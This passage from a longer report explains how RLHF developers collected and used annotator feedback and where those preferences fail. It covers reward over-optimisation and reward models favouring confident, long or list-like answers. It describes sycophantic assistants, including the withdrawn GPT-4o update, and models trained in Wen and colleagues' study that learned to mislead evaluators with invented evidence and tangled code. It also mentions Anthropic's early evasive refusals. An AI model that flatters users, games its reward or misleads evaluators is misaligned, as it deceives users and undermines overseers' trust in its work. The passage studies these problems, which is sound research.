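The contractors then wrote demonstrations. The training set had 12,725, of which 11,295 were for contractors' prompts and 1,430 for customers'. The contractors did less writing than this total suggests, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction by combining it with different sample answers. Most demonstrations were short. Those for contractors' prompts averaged 38 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and half had 18 or fewer.

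For the second dataset, contractors ranked model-written answers to 33,207 prompts, most of which came from customers. The third dataset contained 31,144 customer prompts and no human labels. During reinforcement learning, the model answered these prompts and the reward model scored the answers.

Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which produced many comparisons from little reading. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Judging those 36 pairs separately would have meant reading 72 answers instead of nine. With about 33,000 rankings, the whole dataset held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

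Pairs taken from one ranking are less informative than the same number of separate judgements. If a contractor misreads one of nine answers, the mistake can affect all eight pairs that include it. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data: it learned the particular answers too closely to judge new ones well. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor rank each set.

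### A small model preferred to a large one

Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was given sample answers to steer it towards following instructions.

The small InstructGPT didn't necessarily know more than GPT-3, which often failed to attempt the task. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, while the large InstructGPT wrote one. The training made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, although mixing in some pretraining text recovered most of the loss.

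The choice of data mattered more than the amount. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. Even a version fine-tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations did slightly better than these two, which had been trained on nearly 80 times as many examples. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, and customers seldom requested such tasks.

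The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To find out whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of these 40 people, the researchers hired a second group who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. Reward models also predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. The preferences were therefore not peculiar to individual annotators. But the second group came from the same vendors as the first, so we can't infer from these results whether a wider public would agree.

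The instructions to annotators also affected the model. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspected that this hedging came partly from their advice to annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

OpenAI used the same three stages for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The main change was that annotators wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Workers in Kenya had separately labelled harmful text for OpenAI. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) credits the release with starting a race between AI laboratories and companies.

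### Anthropic's open-ended conversations

Seven months before ChatGPT, the AI company Anthropic described an assistant it had trained without having it imitate paid demonstrations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started from a language model they had trained to behave as if it had just read sample conversations with a good assistant. Crowd workers then talked to it about whatever they liked. At each turn they picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply.

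The researchers collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because the two can conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for advice or help with a task and chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke it, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply.

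Choosing the more harmful reply let workers explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but each choice pushed the conversation further in a harmful direction. The data therefore contained few examples of how a conversation might continue well after a harmful request. Bai and colleagues believed that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used a model's judgements of harmlessness instead of workers' judgements.

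The workers supplied about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The last 22,000 came from about five weeks in which the researchers updated the model roughly once a week, so workers were judging replies from its latest version.

About 80% of the data came from Mechanical Turk and the rest from Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers were faster, but the researchers found it easier to encourage careful work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. They began with US workers on Mechanical Turk who held the site's "master" qualification, and found that roughly 20 people were producing about 80% of the data. They kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, because they expected good writers to be good judges too.

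Anthropic did not select workers for agreement, and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its researchers later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for OpenAI's closely supervised annotators on one set of summaries. Anthropic's workers also rarely checked facts, and often preferred replies with links to nonexistent pages.

The workers' feedback was still useful. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did, though the sample had only about 320 comparisons. The workers' individual errors may have partly cancelled out during training.

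### Llama 2's weekly batches

Meta bought far more feedback for the chat version of its Llama 2 model, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes the purchase in unusual detail. The researchers first had millions of demonstrations from public collections, but results notably improved when they replaced these with a few thousand written by annotators hired through data vendors. The choice of vendor could also markedly affect the finished model.

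Meta's Llama 2 team stopped collecting demonstrations, which are example answers written by annotators, after 27,540. When the team compared 180 human-written answers with the trained model's own, the model's were often about as good, so the team moved more of the annotation effort to comparisons, in which annotators chose the better of two model answers.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose the better one and marked whether it was significantly, moderately, slightly or negligibly better. Annotators supplied 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons as more people joined and became quicker. Meta again separated helpfulness from safety and trained a reward model for each.

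Annotators compared answers in weekly batches because a reward model becomes less accurate as the assistant's answers change, so each round of training needed comparisons of the newest answers. As the models improved, the work became harder because annotators more often found the two answers about equally good. The helpfulness reward model predicted the annotators' choice in 80.7% of comparisons where they had marked one answer "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of those in the weakest preference category. Late comparisons were therefore probably less useful than early ones, although the reward models were still improving with more data at the end.

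### Feedback beside the pretraining text

Developers used much more text for pretraining than annotators contributed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives 400 billion for Anthropic's models, and *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* gives 2 trillion for Llama 2.

| Assistant | Annotators | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Source of labour | Pretraining tokens |
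|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | 12,725 | 200,000 to 1.2 million, from 33,207 rankings | Upwork and Scale AI | 300 billion |
| Anthropic's assistant | Roughly 20 supplied most of the early data | None | About 162,000 | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | 400 billion |
| Llama 2's chat version | A growing team | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | Data vendors | 2 trillion |

InstructGPT's demonstrations, including those the researchers held back for checking, total roughly 620,000 tokens, or one for every 480,000 tokens in GPT-3's pretraining.

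Llama 2's comparisons are harder to put on this scale, because models wrote the answers. Annotators chose between two answers and rated the strength of their preference on four levels, so each choice had eight possible outcomes and fits in three bits. All 1.4 million choices would fit into about 530 kilobytes, not counting the prompts that annotators wrote.

One explanation for such extreme ratios is that pretraining had already given the model its abilities, and feedback only brought them out. Another is that comparisons add something demonstrations cannot, and that even a small amount of it has a large effect.

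### A thousand chosen examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the first explanation the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for the later training.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 demonstrations, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Of these demonstrations, 750 were popular questions and answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote most of the other 250 themselves and adapted the rest from an existing collection.

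Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA sometimes lost track of longer conversations and failed in 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 sample conversations to the training data, it failed in 1 of 46 turns.

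The results support the idea that format takes little data to teach. An earlier hint was that InstructGPT could follow instructions in French, although about 96% of its training data was in English. But LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different pretrained models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Zhou and colleagues also admit that LIMA was less robust than commercial assistants. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA suggested a drug and began to give dosage guidelines.

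LIMA's thousand examples are also a larger dataset than they sound, because the answers were long. Together the answers contain about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than all of InstructGPT's demonstrations. Website users, not paid annotators, wrote the answers taken from websites, and other users' votes helped the researchers choose many of them.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable by looking for the shortest program that gets a given score on a task when it can use a pretrained model. The program might contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's weights.

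On primary-school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, but SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score of 58.4%. After its developers' usual further training, SmolLM3 could reach 82.8%, and very short programs brought it close to that score.

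Pretraining made good performance possible, and later training made it much easier to reach and raised the limit. The higher limit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later training had included practice problems from the same collection. Both main tasks in this part of the study have answers that a program can check, unlike most of what annotators judged in a conversation.

More importantly for the value of paid work, Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the length of the finished program, not the effort needed to find it. A few kilobytes of changes may be enough to make a model helpful, but finding those changes might still take thousands of human judgements.

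### What a comparison adds

*Llama 2* argues that annotators can recognise writing that is better than their own, much as people can criticise a painting without being able to paint.

An early test compared two versions of InstructGPT that had the same pretraining and demonstrations, one of which was also trained with reinforcement learning. Annotators preferred that one 73% of the time, but it had also received more human data, and the researchers didn't put the same effort into more or longer demonstrations for the other. At Anthropic, crowd workers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to real tasks.

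Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, compared imitation and preference training more cleanly by using the same answers for both. They collected pairs of answers from models weaker than the one they wanted to improve. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the better answer in each pair lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it instead to prefer the better answer to the worse one raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5. The preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model from the pairs without a separate reward model.

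A simpler experiment shows why this can happen. A smaller Llama model put an average of 5.9 bold headings in each answer, and the researchers trained it on answers that had fewer:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

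The model trained to imitate answers moved towards using three headings. The model trained on pairs of answers learned to add more headings and went far beyond its training data, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading. Training on comparisons can therefore take a model past the best available example, but it doesn't specify where the model should stop.

This is good evidence that comparisons contain information that demonstrations lack, but weaker evidence for paying people to make them, because no person judged the pairs in Geng and colleagues' main experiment. The researchers assumed that a model with 3 billion parameters writes better answers than one with 1.5 billion. Their results on 11 tests matched those of a leading public method that used GPT-4o, a much stronger model, to choose the preferred answers.

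*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a reward model first can only lose information from the comparisons, and proves that, under idealised conditions, it leads to the same model as training directly on them. Yet in practice, training a reward model first usually works better. Of the explanations tested on a summarising task, the best supported was that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule for judging from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among the models that do well by that rule.

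*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that contrasting demonstrations with reinforcement learning is a mistake, because good enough demonstrations can teach a model something it would not have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, on the other hand, may only make existing behaviour more common.

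The formula for the ideal policy makes the distinction less sharp. It multiplies each answer's starting probability, so the policy can never produce an answer that the starting model had no chance of writing, but the multiplier can be very large. If two-thirds of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the gap in reward is 0.69. With the drift penalty that OpenAI used for summaries (β = 0.05), A's probability relative to B's then grows by a factor of e^(0.69/0.05), or about a million, so the two answers would become equally common even if the starting model wrote A a million times less often than B.

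Real training would rarely get that far in one step, because it can only reward answers that the model happens to write. Collecting new comparisons of each improved model's answers, as Meta did in weekly batches, lets the model get there gradually.

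## Where annotators' preferences depart from quality

Comparisons can change a model so much that it matters what annotators express when they choose. Suppose a user asks what temperature water boils at on the summit of Everest. Answer A gives about 70 °C, because the air pressure is low. Answer B gives 100 °C, with a long explanation of the physics of boiling under three bold headings.

An annotator who knows the subject chooses A because it is true. An annotator who doesn't know the subject and has only two minutes may choose B because it looks thorough. Another may choose B because the guidelines favour full explanations. OpenAI's guidelines probably led InstructGPT to hedge in a similar way. Someone who dislikes headings may choose A without checking either number. On a question about politics or religion, annotators could choose according to their own values.

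The dataset then contains two votes for each answer but not the reasons for them. As with image labels, random errors largely cancel out, but habits that annotators share do not.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well an overall score reflects an answer's faults. One group of crowd workers gave 900 texts, most of them written by models, an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less.

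To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a model's answer to a different request. Workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have formed a general impression first and judged the details by it.

The researchers then produced another 1,500 answers, using hidden instructions that told the model to sound authoritative in some and cautious in others. They checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowd workers overlooked more factual errors when the answer sounded authoritative. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

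Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more assertive. The hidden instructions are better evidence that it did, although the researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators as a partial remedy. This kind of close supervision had worked fairly well for OpenAI's summaries, but instructions can't give annotators knowledge they lack.

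Reward models still favoured confident wording in 2026. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and tested five reward models, including the leader of a public ranking. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the phrase. When the correct answer included the phrase, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

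### Length and lists

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined why RLHF tends to make answers longer. In one experiment, the reward model was trained on 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions. Reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the increase in reward remained. For technical questions, where the preferences came from votes on a website, 53% remained.

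They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On the general questions, judges preferred the resulting model to the starting one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models imitating annotators, and may themselves have been biased towards longer answers.

But length alone doesn't explain this result. The model trained on the length formula averaged only 118 tokens per answer. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141, but judges preferred those answers only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive. Longer answers can also be better, and the human annotators had favoured length only slightly.

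Reward models can exaggerate such slight leanings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they were longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to score it higher (+0.36). In a sample of the reward models' training data, an answer with a list was preferred to one without 65.5% of the time. The models had therefore learned a real pattern, but some applied such patterns too widely.

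Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones that were either concise or padded to about 480 words. When the correct solution was padded, an older reward model picked it more often, but several newer ones picked it less often.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another. It cites an experiment in which balancing the data for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. Fein and colleagues had some success with a narrower correction, which removes the part of a reward model's internal calculation that tracks length. When they used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, accuracy rose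 only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. When asked whether it was sure of its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

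"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human choices encourage models to tell users what they want to hear, using 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the crowd workers' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful replies also had an advantage.

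In a second test, the researchers wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between a reply that persuasively agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2, trained partly on human choices, scored the agreeing reply higher for 45% of the hardest ones.

The researchers deliberately made this test hard. They used a reward model to pick the most appealing of 4,096 attempts at each agreeing reply, and they barred workers from looking anything up. Experts, or workers with a search engine, might well have done better. The reward model also picked less sycophantic replies when the researchers began the conversation by asking for truthful ones.

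In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when a small bias in annotators' choices grows during training. Under light training, agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under stronger training, very high scores matter most, so a few agreeing answers with such scores can increase agreement even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

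The formula for the ideal policy shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief in half of its answers, and annotators prefer agreement 55% of the time. The gap in reward is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. With the drift penalty OpenAI used for summaries (β = 0.05), the ideal policy would agree about 98% of the time. If the starting model agreed only once in 1,000 answers, the ideal policy would agree about 5% of the time, so starting with a reliable model limits the effect somewhat.

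Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. But an assistant should agree with users who are right. Fein and colleagues tried to remove agreement bias from reward models in the same way as length bias, but could not reduce wrong agreement without reducing correct agreement or causing other problems. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they got right without the suggestion.

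### Rising rewards and falling quality

Training can exploit all of these biases, and the damage can grow as training continues. In reward over-optimisation, a policy's reward-model scores keep rising while its outputs get worse by the standard those scores were supposed to predict.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when answers are optimised against a learned reward model. Measuring this with people would take a great many comparisons, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of annotators and treated its scores as the true preference. This model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on these choices. When they optimised answers against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell.

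One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, the true score followed this formula:

true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here a sets how quickly answers improve at first, and b sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels the improvement. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Larger reward models delayed the decline. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

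Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose each reward is the sum of true quality and an independent random error, both with bell-shaped distributions of the same width. When an answer has an unusually high reward, on average half of its advantage comes from quality and half from error. Selecting for high rewards would then still raise quality, though by less than the scores suggest. For quality to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, perhaps growing larger for the unusual answers that training finds.

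In Stiennon and colleagues' earlier work with real annotators, people eventually tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for drifting from the original model did no more than stopping training early would have.

Buying more comparisons helps, but slowly. With fewer than about 2,000, Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

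√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm. That allows roughly twice as much divergence before over-optimisation becomes a danger, but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a large reward model again stood in for annotators.

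### Approval without correctness

These experiments treat the judge's choices as correct by definition, so they can't show what happens when people are fooled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using human evaluators and tasks with known answers. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and another wrote short programs.

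For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their work more often and accepted more of their mistakes:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
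|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests evaluators tried. Its reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, not on human choices. The researchers chose this check to imitate how students judged programs.

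The experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the texts from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the text at all. Training could therefore do little to reward correct answers, but it could still reward persuasive arguments.

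Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts, used a newer Llama model and had it reason step by step. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only the experiment with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation.

The original results remain good evidence that people accept more mistakes from a model trained to satisfy an uninformed judge, but they are weak evidence that well-run RLHF has this effect. Wen and colleagues' additional experiments support this reading. When they rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. Using annotators with the expertise, time and material to check an answer should therefore reduce the effect, although neither research team compared annotators with different levels of expertise.

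Another possible remedy is to have models help annotators by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or arguing opposite sides of a question. Wen and colleagues recommend more work on such help, but note that researchers had rarely tested it on subtle, misleading errors, where annotators need it most.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

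The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The company does not say whether that signal came from paid annotators, other models or something else. Users' ratings therefore seem to have contributed to the problem, but the case provides little evidence about the role of paid annotators.

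Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The update did well in a trial with a small number of users and in most of OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It later said this was the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

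Users may well be more lenient than annotators towards flattery, because they are the ones being flattered. The workers in Sharma and colleagues' test were judging replies to someone else's misconception. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people interacted with either a sycophantic model or a more neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

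### Whose preferences?

InstructGPT's two groups of annotators came from the same vendors. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared choices from three more varied sources. In the first, Anthropic's crowd workers chose replies as if they had written the requests themselves. In the second, users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, voted on replies from competing models. The third was Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators from five countries, designed to study diverse values.

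A language model graded how strongly each reply validated the user. The table shows how often the chosen reply was more validating than the alternative, minus how often it was less validating, in percentage points:

| Source of choices | All claims by users | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena users | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment annotators | +1.5 | −2.3 |

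The overall preference for validation was modest and often strongest where the user was right. This weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter because they like flattery. The large figure for Chatbot Arena is consistent with users being more lenient than annotators, but the three datasets also contain different requests and replies, so we can't attribute the differences to the people alone.

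A more varied group of annotators doesn't guarantee a model that reflects them all. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer a blunt answer and 40% always prefer a gentle one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the blunt answer a reward score ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher, the same as if every annotator slightly preferred it. Training can amplify this gap until the model almost never gives the gentle answer, even though the data recorded the minority's preference.

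Developers could avoid this by keeping different annotators' choices separate and matching the model's answers to each user, but this may also make the model agree with users when it shouldn't. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased such inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points.

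## Replacing annotators' ratings with AI feedback, tests and rubrics

Human comparisons were slow and expensive to collect, and reward models could exaggerate any bias in them. From 2022, developers increasingly looked for substitutes. They had a model choose between two answers, had a program check whether an answer was correct, or had a model score an answer against criteria an expert had written. People still contribute to all these methods, but they judge far fewer answers.

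### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's first assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, because crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Changing this behaviour would have meant collecting new comparisons. It was also hard to tell from the existing ones what the model was learning, since nobody can read and summarise tens of thousands of choices. *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, replaced the workers' harmlessness comparisons with 16 written principles, called a constitution.

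In the first stage, a model revised its own answers. The researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which usually complied with harmful requests. When they asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They picked a principle at random and told the model to criticise its answer using that principle, then rewrite it. The new answer advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble. They repeated this four times for each request, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. With large models, leaving out the criticism made almost no difference.

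In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers, A and B, to each harmful request. The researchers gave a feedback model both answers and a principle for choosing between them. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers used the probability the feedback model assigned to each answer instead of only its final choice. If it gave A 70% and B 30%, they trained the reward model towards a 70% preference for A, which is more informative than one annotator's click. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

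The researchers trained the reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, 42,496 of the harmful requests and a few sample criticisms for the model to follow. The researchers said that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that a wider group should revise them.

Crowd workers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was almost never evasive. But the test did not isolate the effect of replacing human judgement with AI judgement, because the workers who made the earlier comparisons were not told to mark down evasive replies, while those who tested the finished assistants were told to prefer replies that explained their objection. Human comparisons collected under the new instructions might have worked just as well.

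Training on AI feedback could also lead to over-optimisation. After too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests.

### Testing AI feedback against human feedback

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a more direct test. They had a language model, PaLM 2, compare pairs of answers that people had already compared. They then trained one reward model on the human choices and another on PaLM 2's. The order of the answers could influence PaLM 2's choice, so they asked it about each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

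Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. In a third task, evaluators judged 88% of replies harmless after training on AI feedback and 76% after training on human feedback. The human feedback for that task came from Anthropic's early harmlessness comparisons, collected by a method that Bai and colleagues had advised others not to use, so better human data might have narrowed the gap.

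Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Combining AI and human feedback did no better than human feedback alone.

The version of PaLM 2 that labelled the answers was much larger than the model being trained, so the trained model may have improved by learning from a more capable one. But when the researchers used a labelling model of the same size for summaries, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. For helpful conversation, they had the starting model rate answers from 1 to 10 and used its ratings directly as the reward. People preferred the trained model 66% of the time. This fits the idea that judging an answer is easier than writing one.

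### Model judges and experts

Almost anyone can judge a summary of a Reddit post. Specialist work is a harder test, partly because specialists disagree with each other.

Recent models agree with experts about research ideas roughly as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. The exception was soundness, on which the experts also agreed least. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a smaller test, with only ten pairs of research reports, in which experts chose between the reports in each pair. GPT-5.5 matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time.

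In medicine, model judges' rate of agreement with experts depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which model judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first measure is much more lenient because the judge only has to match one expert.

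In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), model judges and clinical specialists compared the same answers. They generally agreed on which AI system was best but ranked the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its average correlation was −0.2. A developer who used such a judge for training would risk teaching the model to write like the judge.

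*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested how well GPT-4o could mark a Polish legal examination when given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. Its marks for style were close to the human committee's, but it gave higher marks for substance and overlooked many of the legal weaknesses the committee had found. The crowd workers who gave the top rank to smooth but poor summaries had a similar weakness. GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper came out, and newer ones may do better.

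People and models working together often did better than either alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) measured how often different methods reproduced an existing set of human preference labels:

| Who chose the better answer | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
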